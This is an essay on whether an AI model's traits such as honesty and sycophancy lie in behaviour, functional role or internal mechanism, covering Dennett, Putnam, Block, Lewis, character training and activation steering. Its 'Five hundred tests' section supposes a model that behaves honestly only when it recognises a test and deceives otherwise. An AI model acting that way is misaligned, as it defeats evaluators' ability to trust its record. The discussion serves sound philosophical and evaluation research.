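# Whether an AI Model's Character Traits Lie in Its Behaviour or in the Internal States That Cause It

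## What it means to say that an AI model has a character trait

A character trait is a lasting feature, such as honesty or sycophancy (the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them), that people cite to explain how someone behaves across many situations. People now describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same way, calling one model cautious and another a flatterer. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what has to be true of a model for such a description to be correct.

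Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest, and the model passes every honesty test. It admits when it does not know something, reports mistakes in its own code, and refuses to tell a customer that a faulty product works. One observer concludes from the results that the model is honest, while another concludes only that it behaves honestly when tested. They agree about what the model did in the tests but disagree about what would make it honest.

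On one view, an AI model is honest if it acts honestly and would go on doing so in situations that nobody has tried. Honesty in this sense includes dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as a glass tends to break if someone drops it. Crediting a model with a trait solely because of what it does or would do is a behaviour-only ascription. On a second view, a model is honest if it has an internal state with the right functional role, meaning the typical causes and effects of honesty, including effects on other internal states. The most demanding view requires a mechanism, which is the particular structure in this model, called the realizer, that plays the role.

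An observer can accept that honesty lies in behaviour and still doubt that a model is honest, because they have seen only some of its behaviour. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor then suspects that the student cheated or memorised the questions. An observer who worries that an apparently honest model is like this student wants a wider range of tests. If they would still hesitate after seeing everything the model would ever do, they want something other than behaviour.

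### Behaviourism, dispositionalism and interpretationism

Three theories in the philosophy of mind tie mental states to what a system does or would do. Philosophers developed them mainly for belief and desire, but they extend easily to traits.

Behaviourists hold that a mental state is nothing more than a set of dispositions to behave. On this view, honesty would consist of many tendencies, such as answering truthfully when asked and correcting false impressions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which theories would imply that AI systems have minds. They set behaviourism aside as unpopular among philosophers and cognitive scientists, but note that it would allow artificial systems to have beliefs.

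A dispositionalist also identifies the state with a set of dispositions, but one that includes cognitive dispositions (tendencies to enter other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion or forming a plan) as well as dispositions to behave. Some versions add phenomenal dispositions (tendencies to have certain conscious experiences). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory "wide" if it includes conscious experience and "narrow" if it doesn't. On a wide theory, an AI model with no conscious experiences is at best a borderline case of having the state.

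Schwitzgebel defends a wide theory in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, using personality traits as his model for belief. He argues that to be an extravert is just to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. An extravert's brain produces this pattern of dispositions, but the trait is the pattern itself, so a creature with a radically different brain and exactly the same dispositions would be exactly as extraverted. For AI systems whose consciousness is in doubt, he proposes a separate term, "belief*", which requires the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions and leaves open whether the system has experiences. One could define "honesty*" in the same way.

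Interpretationists hold that to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational in light of them. An interpreter has to work out these beliefs and desires together, from the model's behaviour as a whole. Suppose a model states a falsehood. Whether it lied depends on what it believed, and what it believed depends on which set of beliefs and aims makes best sense of everything else it does. A behaviourist could in principle identify honest responses one at a time, but an interpretationist can't judge whether the model is honest without first judging what it believes.

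An example from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrates the differences. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, a language model controls each resident, and a program stores that resident's goals and memories as sentences. One resident, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like.

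- A behaviourist would find the desire for a party in the inviting and asking, and in the tendency to do more of the same.
- A dispositionalist can add that the stored goal shapes the resident's plans, and that goals influence which new observations it attends to.
- An interpretationist would point out that, without the goal, little unites a long day of separate conversations.

None of the three requires a particular internal structure, only some structure that produces the dispositions. Representationalists do, because they take belief and desire to depend on representations inside the believer's head. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act as separate questions.

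### Three stances and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. His *True Believers* (1981) gives everyday examples of each.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when foreseeing what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, one can predict that a chess computer will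 not take your knight by reasoning that it knows it would then lose its rook and does not want to.

The design stance and the intentional stance each make prediction easier by assuming something about the system. The design stance assumes that the system works as designed, so its predictions fail when the system breaks. Dennett says that predicting an alarm clock full of liquid helium, for example, requires going back to physics. The intentional stance assumes rationality, so its predictions also fail where the design falls short of rational. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already applied all three stances to a single chess computer. Its opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance.

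In 1971 Dennett said only that one can explain and predict some systems by ascribing beliefs to them, a strategy he called the intentional stance. He left open whether they "really" have any beliefs. By 1981 he held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He wanted to keep something of two views of belief that people usually treat as rivals. In one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an examination could settle. In the other, it is like having style or talent, which is partly a matter of interpretation. Dennett argued that belief is objective, but that one can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts.

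*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the intentional stance is often helpful with language models, but harder to apply to them than to humans or animals. A model's apparent beliefs shift easily with context, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If an experimenter tells a model something false, the model may believe it or may only be playing along, and it is hard to tell which.

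A trait may be real, rather than a useful fiction, even if observers ascribe it in order to predict behaviour. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends this view of belief with an idea from information theory. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing every dot in a grid of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, but if the dots form bars, describing the bars and noting any exceptions takes far fewer. The exceptions count as noise, and a simple description with some noise may be more useful than an exact one that is laborious to use. It is easy to predict that a person will duck when a brick comes flying by considering their beliefs and desires, but hopeless to do so by tracing every photon and nerve signal. Applied to traits, the proposal is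 that honesty is real if "this model is honest" compresses a vast record of separate responses and predicts new ones.

Dennett contrasted this with the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears in structures in the brain. Dennett replied that the order we see in behaviour might be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which has that order itself. He also accepted that two interpreters of one person might each predict well over the long run, disagree about crucial cases, and dismiss their own wrong predictions as noise, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. The two observers of the honest model could end up in this position. They disagree about what the model does when nobody is testing it, and although a run of such cases would normally favour one reading, Dennett's argument implies that it need not.

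Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, apply the real-patterns test to the characters that language models play. They compare a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which two players act out a queen and a bard. Treating the queen and the bard as having minds helps to predict the game, but a simpler account, in which only the two players have minds, predicts it more robustly. Keeling and Street argue that no such simpler account better predicts conversations with a language model, so the characters in them plausibly have minds of their own. Their argument depends on interpretationism, which they do not try to prove. They also locate the character in the exchange between user and model, so it remains an open question whether an honest character's honesty belongs to the model.

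### Character training

A persona is a character that a model can take on, with its own manner, opinions and traits. The helpful assistant that most users meet is a persona that developers have shaped on purpose. Character training is meant to give a model the traits its developer has specified. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a form of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a written list of principles. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models to follow a published document called the Model Spec. The companies do not publish the full details of their training, but in *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a version that anyone can inspect.

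Their procedure has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A separate "teacher" model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without seeing it. Training then pushes that model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own.
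3. The model writes 10,000 pieces of reflection on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers train it further on all of these, so that it picks up details of the character that the constitution left out.

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models on eleven personas, including a sycophantic one and one that hid malice inside apparently helpful advice. To measure the result, they offered a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had another model judge the choice from the reply. They used this test instead of asking the models to describe themselves because other work had found that such self-reports match human impressions only weakly. Over 25,000 of these judgments gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training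 to 0.87 after training on the same personas. The trained characters also held up better than characters produced by instructions alone against prompts that try to break a role.

All of those measurements are of behaviour. Someone who thinks a trait is a pattern of behaviour could count a broad and persistent shift of this kind as the trait itself, while someone who thinks it is a functional state or a mechanism would ask what the training changed inside the model.

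### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, for each token. These numbers are called activations. Each list can represent a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space along which some property, such as honesty, appears to vary.

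The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Researchers collect replies that show the property and replies that do not, record the activations at one layer for both sets, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(activations with the property) − mean(activations without it)

Suppose a model had only two activations per reply. Two honest replies give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two dishonest replies give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The direction is v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

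A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, and v can be used as a crude one. A reply's score is 3 times its first activation plus its second. The honest replies score 10 and 18, and the dishonest ones score 5 and 3. The point halfway between the honest and dishonest means, (2.5, 1.5), scores 9, which can be the cut-off. A new reply with activations (4, 0) scores 12, which is above the cut-off, so the probe labels it honest.

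Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Adding v to the dishonest reply at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 3), which scores 15. Subtracting v from the honest reply at (3, 1) moves it to (0, 0), which scores 0. Arithmetic guarantees these changes in score, so researchers want to know whether the text changes too, once the later layers have processed the altered activations. They can also follow the change through those layers. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant and other personas, runs each of forty prompts through the model twice, once with a chosen internal feature added and once with it subtracted. It then measures how far apart the two runs are at later layers along a difference-of-means direction.

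A difference of means picks up whatever differs between the two sets of replies. If the honest replies also happen to be longer, v will partly be a direction for length. *Steering at the Source* (2026) raises a related problem with the residual stream, the running total of all earlier layers' outputs, where researchers usually add the direction. The residual stream mixes the persona with facts, places and dates, and the paper hypothesizes that this unrelated material is why strong steering can make a model's text incoherent. For an "evil" persona, the direction turned sharply at one layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 14 in a Llama model) and then stayed steady, which suggested a narrower place to intervene.

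A single trait word also does not always correspond to a single direction. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports steering with a different vector for each of three separately scored components of empathy, at eight layers and several strengths, with 200 samples for each combination. When the part each vector shared with the other two was removed, the remainder still pushed the scores the same way as before.

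## Arguments that behaviour alone does not fix a trait

Philosophers have offered several arguments that could justify hesitating to call a model honest, even after seeing everything it would ever do. They made most of these arguments against behaviourism about pain, desire and intelligence. They were not thinking about character traits, and some of the arguments apply to honesty better than others.

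### Desires lead to action only alongside beliefs

Probably the most influential of these arguments is the holism objection, which Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. It holds that nobody can say what a single mental state makes a person do without mentioning the person's other mental states. Block uses the example of an ice cream cone. Suppose a behaviourist defines wanting a cone as a set of dispositions, such as the disposition to grasp one when someone holds it out. A person who wants ice cream will do that only if they recognise it as ice cream, do not suspect that it is, say, axle grease offered as a joke, and have no stronger conflicting wish, such as a wish not to owe anyone a favour. The behaviourist can add these conditions to the definition, but they mention a belief and another desire, each of which needs a definition with conditions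 of its own.

Honesty and sycophancy cannot be defined by a list of outputs. A false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, and a model can also be dishonest without saying anything false. For example, it might volunteer a trivial fault in a product so that the customer will not ask about a serious one. Similarly, a sycophantic model will criticise a user harshly if it believes the user despises flattery.

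A dispositionalist can accept this by defining several states at once. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote two definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A person desires something if they are inclined to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. A person believes something if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that belief and all their others were true. The definitions depend on each other but don't refer to how the system works inside. The drawback, which interpretationists already accept, is that nobody can judge a single answer on its own.

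Holism also leads to a more damaging objection. If behaviour depends on a whole group of mental states, two different groups might produce the same behaviour. Someone might groan because they are in pain and have ordinary preferences, or because they feel no pain but desperately want to seem in pain. Someone else might be in pain but want just as strongly to hide it.

### Super-Spartans

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a whole society of people who hide their pain. His target was logical behaviourism, a claim about what words for mental states mean. In its strongest form, it held that any statement about the mind translates into statements about actual or possible behaviour. Putnam thought that no philosopher still believed this, so he aimed at a weaker version, on which the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees at least some connection with behaviour, if only one that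 normally holds. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the weaker version is right, "this person is in pain" entails something about how the person behaves or normally would behave.
2. There could be people who feel pain and never show it or report it. The description contains no hidden contradiction.
3. Of these people, it is true that they are in pain and false that they behave, even normally, as people in pain do.
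4. So "this person is in pain" does not, by itself, entail anything about behaviour.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which Putnam builds up to in stages. His super-Spartans are adults who, for ideological reasons, have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They dislike pain as much as anyone and may admit to feeling it, in a pleasant, even voice. To answer the objection that their children still cry, Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the ideology. Finally, he removes the verbal reports by imagining an "X-world" where people have hidden their pain for so long that they pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that the pain is intolerable and that screaming would disgrace the family, but will not say so.

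Putnam held that pain normally causes pain behaviour, much as a virus causes polio. Once researchers had found the virus, doctors said that some patients with every symptom had not had polio. They could discover this because they had been using "polio" to mean whatever normally caused the symptoms. Someone who thinks of honesty in the same way will accept that a model could show every sign of honesty without being honest.

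A behaviourist may object that the story is empty because nobody could tell an X-worlder in pain from someone who had no idea what pain was. Putnam answers that one could examine their brains. He first considers an electrical spike that accompanies pain in ordinary human brains, but grants that this correlation would not settle the matter, because X-worlders might differ from other people. He then imagines that human brains give off waves which a simple code turns into English sentences, and that these sentences match what people are thinking. If the waves from X-worlders' brains decoded equally well, into complaints about pain, chance would not be a plausible explanation. Yet he allows that even this evidence could mislead, since scientists might later detect a second kind of wave that decodes into the X-worlders' gloating about having fooled the Earth people with the first.

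Putnam's X-worlders feel pain but never show it, and a comparable case for honesty is a model with an honest internal state that never shows. Suppose a model represents the truth and tends to state it, but an operator's instructions override this tendency in every conversation. This case is less convincing than Putnam's because honesty, unlike pain, is at least partly a matter of what one does, so someone who longs to tell the truth but always lies has at most a wish to be honest.

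Behaviourists also have an answer to this argument. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, they have typically claimed only that people in different states of mind would behave differently in some situation, and that others could detect the difference. The model would tell the truth if the operator withdrew the instructions, which is a difference of this kind. Putnam considered a similar case, in which a super-Spartan converts to our ways and starts to wince. He thought it absurd that we could properly ascribe pain to the whole community only because this one convert had lived. A dispositionalist can reply that we could have properly ascribed it without the convert, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

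Honest behaviour without honesty is much harder to dismiss. Block observes that we can easily imagine someone perfectly pretending to be in pain, but not perfectly pretending to be intelligent, because any system that could pretend so well would have to be intelligent. Honesty is like pain here. A model could give honest answers because its overriding aim is to appear honest. It would need a good idea of what an honest model would say, but it would not need to be honest.

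### The lookup-table machine

To make the same kind of case against behaviourism about intelligence, Block needed a system that does very little and does not pretend. He chose a lookup table, which is a stored list of answers. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the small example of a program that multiplies two numbers between 1 and 100. The program can calculate each product, or it can store all 10,000 products in advance and look up the one it needs.

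By intelligence, Block means thought or reason of any kind, not being cleverer than someone else. He starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Defining intelligence as passing this test would make the test infallible by decree, and judges are easy to fool. Block therefore improves the definition on the behaviourist's behalf. He drops the judge, and he replaces the disposition to respond sensibly with the capacity to do so, so that a paralysed person or someone feigning stupidity still counts as intelligent. He can then argue against the best version:

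1. On the behaviourist view, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a list of all those in which one party responds sensibly could in principle exist.
3. A machine that searched this list would have the capacity to respond sensibly for an hour.
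4. The machine would have no intelligence.
5. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on the processing that produces the responses.

The machine's programmers write out all the sensible conversations, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. Any pun the machine makes is one that a programmer thought of.

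Block anticipates the objection that, by this reasoning, every machine's intelligence would belong to its designers. He replies that designers could give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own. His argument also does not depend on where the list came from. A machine with the same list that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

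His argument only rules out one kind of processing and does not establish which kind a thinker must have. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work quite differently, and says that it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Applied to traits, his argument does not support the claim that honesty must have the same realizer in every system.

A version of the machine that behaved honestly would contain only conversations in which one party is honest. It would admit mistakes, warn customers about faulty products and decline to flatter, however anyone questioned it. But it would have no belief about whether a product was faulty and no aim of informing anyone. If honesty requires saying what one believes, the machine would not be honest.

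### What the replies concede

Dennett replied that the table is physically impossible. It would have to be larger than the visible universe, and the machine would have to search it trillions of times faster than light travels. Block had already roughly estimated the table's size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's test uses a hundred of them, the number of possible conversations is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

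Block reports that Dennett told him he held an amended view, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, meaning a search that multiplies in size with every further step. Block thinks this abandons the purely behavioural view, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Many different mechanisms could meet this weak condition, but no amount of behaviour meets it by definition.

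Whether a memorizing machine could physically exist matters to anyone who tests real systems. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber considers how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of nature. He accepts that passing a Turing Test does not logically prove intelligence, but argues that the test can reveal the extra conditions that intelligence requires. On this view, good conversation is evidence about internal structure, because only some structures could produce it in our universe.

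The table is physically impossible, but that helps much less with honesty, because a pretender needs only a motive and some knowledge of how honest people talk. Block also describes a robot whose computer uses a theory of your psychology to work out what you would say in each situation. This need not require an explosively growing search. He suggests, while admitting that he has not fully argued it, that the robot would simulate your thoughts without thinking them. A language model that worked out what an honest assistant would say, and then said it, would closely resemble this robot.

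Another reply is to count everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise. This achieves little against the lookup table, because the definition Block attacked already included what a system would do, and the machine has a sensible response to every remark anyone might have made. A defender of the reply could demand a test of unlimited length, but no human would live long enough to pass a test lasting five hundred years. Saying that humans could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and steady motivation relies on memory and motivation, which are parts of the mind.

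Counterfactual behaviour does much more to separate an honest model from a pretender, but the right conditions are hard to state. Block writes a disposition as a set of statements of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". A capacity needs a longer form, "if internal state *s* and input *i* occur, output *o* follows". The conditional that people care about for honesty is of this second kind, because it says that the model would still report its mistake if it believed that nobody would check. An evaluator controls the input and can write in the prompt that nobody will check, but the model may take the prompt for a test or fiction. An appeal to counterfactual behaviour therefore either leaves out the conditional that matters most or refers to something inside the model.

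The most developed reply enlarges the set of dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, says that having a trait means matching a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of tendencies people associate with the trait. For a hot temper, these include flaring up at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. No single tendency is essential, and circumstances can excuse a failure to show one. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but deny it because he is stingy, or keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. Neither the denial nor the silence counts against his having the belief, because in other circumstances he would act, think and feel like someone who has it.

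This lets Schwitzgebel answer both Putnam and Chisholm. Putnam's super-Spartans still have the thoughts and feelings that go with their pain, and their ideology excuses the missing behaviour. Schwitzgebel grants Chisholm's point about holism, that nobody can define mental states without mentioning other mental states, but says he never set out to define them that way.

The account also covers mixed cases. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, who sincerely tells a friend that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but doesn't believe the boy's own denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks a full description of her dispositions leaves no further question about what she really believes. He could say the same of a model that is scrupulous with users but cheats on programming tasks.

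Schwitzgebel concedes that cognitive dispositions count as well as outward ones, but not that architecture counts, and in his later work he tries to keep the concession small. There, he treats the cognitive states as placeholders in a network that behaviour and conscious experience ultimately define. If a system has no experiences, only behaviour remains to define the network, and it is unclear whether the account excludes the lookup table. One of his conditions for belief* is that when a model's other beliefs* imply something relevant, the model should commonly state it, or enter a state that makes stating it later more likely. The lookup table arguably enters such a state, because after each exchange it has narrowed its search to conversations that fit everything said so far.

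A disagreement about explanation underlies this. If someone says that a model admitted a mistake because it is honest, Putnam would take honesty to be an inner cause, like the virus in a doctor's explanation of an illness. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it was fragile, and that fragility is a disposition. If trait explanations work the same way, their success does not show that honesty is an inner cause.

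### Five hundred tests

Most doubts about real models do not depend on any of this, because nobody has ever seen all of a model's behaviour. Suppose that model A is honest in every situation. Model B behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test, which it does with probability *q*, and otherwise misbehaves with probability *d*. B fails a test only if it misses the fact that it is a test and then misbehaves, which has probability (1 − *q*)*d*. If the tests are independent and catch all misbehaviour, B passes *n* of them with probability

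(1 − (1 − *q*)*d*)ⁿ.

The table assumes that *d* is 0.2, so B misbehaves in one in five of the conversations it does not classify as tests. It gives B's chance of passing 500 tests and the number of tests needed to reduce its chance of passing them all to 5%.

| Chance that B recognises a test (*q*) | Failures to expect in 500 tests | Chance that B passes all 500 | Tests needed to cut that chance to 5% |
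|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.00004 | about 150 |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 0.37 | about 1,500 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 0.90 | about 15,000 |

A perfect score is almost conclusive evidence against B if *q* = 0.9, but only weak evidence if *q* = 0.99. In the latter case, someone who began by thinking A and B equally likely should be only about 73% confident that they have A. Making the tests harder to recognise, so that *q* falls from 0.99 to 0.9, strengthens the evidence roughly as much as running ten times as many tests.

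Assuming the tests are independent overstates the evaluator's chance of detecting B. If all 500 tests share a format, B may recognise either all of them or none, in which case it passes them all with a probability of at least *q*, however many there are.

None of this is an argument against behaviour-only ascription. A and B behave differently, and a behaviourist who knew what B does outside tests could easily call it dishonest. The evaluator has sampled the wrong conversations, and better samples would help. *Behaviorism's Unlikely Encore*, an essay on whether chatbots are conscious, makes the related point that behaviour can still be evidence for a mental state, since the critics of behaviourism showed only that behaviour does not define one.

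The philosophical claim needs a different imaginary model, C, which believes that every conversation is a test, including those with real users, and therefore never deceives anyone. C would treat any proof that nobody was watching as part of a more elaborate test, so no prompt would reveal a difference between C and A. According to an essay from the Royal Institute of Philosophy, imaginary cases of total pretence are contradictions in terms, because a total pretence would be a way of life. A user who only wants truthful answers may well agree with the essay, and has no reason to prefer A to C.

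Developers do have a reason, because they keep changing their models. C might start to deceive people if further training made it less suspicious, while the same training would leave A honest. A behaviourist could count this as another fact about what C would do, but only with a different internal state.

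## Functionalism: traits as states defined by what they cause

Functionalists accept that a difference inside a model can matter even when its behaviour stays the same, but only if it is a difference in functional role. On this view, an honest model differs from one that merely fears getting caught because different things cause their honest answers.

David Lewis's *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) uses the example of a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. People can use the word "unlocked" correctly without knowing what is inside the lock. Inside is a row of slotted discs, and setting the combination lines up the slots, which allows the lock to open. So for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots aligned. Lewis insisted that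 we deduce this from what the word means and how the lock works, rather than adopt it for the sake of a simpler theory.

### The Ramsey-Lewis method

Defining a mental state is harder, because its role includes effects on other mental states that also need definitions. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) solves this by defining the whole group at once. Lewis imagines a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names before, but they understand them from the story, because X is whoever did the things that X does in it. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z.

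For mental states, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the platitudes about what causes each state, what it causes, and how it affects the others. A platitude here is something that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows.
2. Join them into one long statement. Since a few platitudes may be wrong, count the statement as true if most of them are.
3. Replace every name of a mental state with a variable, and begin the statement with "there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that". This gives a Ramsey sentence, which takes its name from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.
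4. Define the names as standing for whichever states make the sentence true, provided that only one set of states does.

If T[*t*] is the original statement, where *t* stands for the whole list of names, then the Ramsey sentence is ∃*x* T[*x*], and *t* is defined as the *x* such that T[*x*].

A list of platitudes for sycophancy in a language model might look like this:

- Signs of the user's opinion, such as a proud remark about a draft, lead the model to estimate what the user wants to hear.
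- The draft itself leads the model to form its own assessment.
- When the estimate and the assessment favour different answers, sycophancy pulls the answer towards the estimate.
- When they favour the same answer, or the user has given no sign of an opinion, sycophancy makes no difference.
- Sycophancy leaves the model's own assessment as it was.
- All of this holds across many subjects and users.

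Let *s* stand for sycophancy, *u* for the model's estimate of the user's opinion and *a* for the model's own assessment. The Ramsey sentence is then: there are states *s*, *u* and *a* such that signs of the user's opinion tend to cause *u*; the draft tends to cause *a*; when *u* and *a* would separately lead to different answers, *s* tends to move the answer towards the one *u* would lead to; otherwise *s* makes no difference; and *s* does not alter *a*. The only psychological word left is "opinion", which a longer version would replace in the same way. A model is sycophantic if it has three states that fit this description and stays in state *s* over time.

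An example with invented numbers shows what the internal clauses add. Suppose that a model would privately give a draft 3 out of 10, that it estimates the user hopes for 9, and that *s* moves the answer halfway from one to the other. It announces a 6. It would have announced a 3 if the user had given no sign of an opinion, and a 2 if the user had seemed to want a harsh 1. A gullible model, by contrast, treats the user's pride as evidence that the draft is good, raises its own assessment to 6 and reports it sincerely. The user gets the same answer from both models, but the gullible one does not satisfy the definition, because the user's opinion has altered *a*. The difference could surface later if the user asked each model to revise the draft on its own, because the sycophantic model would know about faults that the gullible one no longer recognised.

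The method defines the states together, so either all of their names apply to a model or none do. For example, a model with no assessment of its own could repeat users' opinions back to them without being sycophantic, because it would have no assessment to suppress.

Real systems rarely fit a story exactly, and Lewis allowed for this. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the names still refer to the three people of whom the story is nearly true. Similarly, a model that flatters people about their poems but never about their arithmetic might fit the story of sycophancy closely enough to count as sycophantic. Cases where two sets of states fit equally well are harder. In 1972 Lewis was inclined to say that the names would then refer to nothing. By the time of *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he thought it might be better to call them ambiguous. If one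 mechanism in a model inflates its praise and an unrelated one makes it give in when users object, "sycophancy" could be ambiguous.

### Roles and realizers

Functionalists disagree about whether a trait's name refers to a causal role or to the internal state that fills it. Two models could both satisfy the definition through different mechanisms. In model D, a single direction in the activations shifts answers towards the user's opinion. In model E, which has a different design, many small adjustments spread over the layers together have the same effect.

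Role functionalists say that sycophancy is the property of having some state that plays the role. D and E both have this property, so they share the trait in the full sense. Realizer functionalists, such as Lewis, say that sycophancy is the state that plays the role in a given kind of system. On this view, sycophancy in D is a direction and sycophancy in E is a set of adjustments, so the two models have different states with the same name.

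Both camps can agree that "D and E are both sycophantic" is true. Lewis accepted that everything in pain shares a property, that of being in whatever state plays the pain role for things of its kind, but he denied that this shared property causes anything. He compared treating it as a cause to saying that meat fried in the Melbourne suburb of Footscray cooked because it had the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when in fact it cooked because it was fried.

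This is a version of what philosophers call the causal exclusion problem. If a nerve event fully explains why someone winced, the higher-level property of being in some state that plays the pain role adds nothing to the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) notes that the problem is supposed to arise for dispositions in general, so it also threatens Schwitzgebel's comparison of traits with the fragility of glass. Role functionalists think realizer functionalism has a worse fault. Much of functionalism's appeal was that creatures with different bodies could literally share a state of mind, and realizer functionalists give that up.

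For AI models, each view suits a different job. A developer who wants to remove sycophancy from D has to change the internal state that causes it, and removing D's direction tells them little about how to remove sycophancy from E. Someone comparing models from several companies needs a property that all the models could share.

The disagreement can also look larger than it is. Lewis describes two calculators that add in the same way, except that a switch determines whether each stores the carried digit in register A or register B. The same state plays the carrying role in both machines, because in each it is a state of whichever register the switch selects. Similarly, if two training runs of the same design produced the same mechanism in different coordinates, a realizer functionalist could count it as one state.

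### Common sense or science

Lewis took his platitudes from common sense, while psychofunctionalists take each state's causal role from the best scientific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory could distinguish depression from sadness or listlessness even where ordinary intuition can't tell their causes and effects apart. It could also drop states for which there is no evidence, possibly including buyer's regret.

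Suppose that D's pull grows steadily as the user's opinion becomes clearer, while E's is absent until the user insists and then appears all at once. The platitudes don't cover this difference, so a common-sense functionalist says D and E have the same trait. A scientific functionalist would say they have different traits if the best theory of sycophancy treats gradual flattery and sudden surrender as separate processes.

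A scientific functionalist also has to choose which science will define the trait. A theory of human flatterers will probably include fear of disapproval and hope of advancement, and perhaps no language model will then qualify as sycophantic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the same point about belief. AI systems differ so much from people internally that a psychofunctionalist may deny that they believe anything, whereas Lewis's version implies more or less directly that the residents of Smallville have beliefs. A theory built from studies of language models would avoid this difficulty, but if its definition of "sycophancy" differed greatly from the everyday platitudes, critics could fairly object that the researchers were describing something else.

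### What remains of the contrast with behaviourism

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that narrow dispositionalism, the version that leaves out conscious experience, is a functionalist theory. A disposition to draw a conclusion from a belief is a causal link between two internal states. A full list of a state's dispositions to cause behaviour and other mental states therefore describes a functional role. They add that Stalnaker, at least, defines the states on such a list by how they help to explain behaviour.

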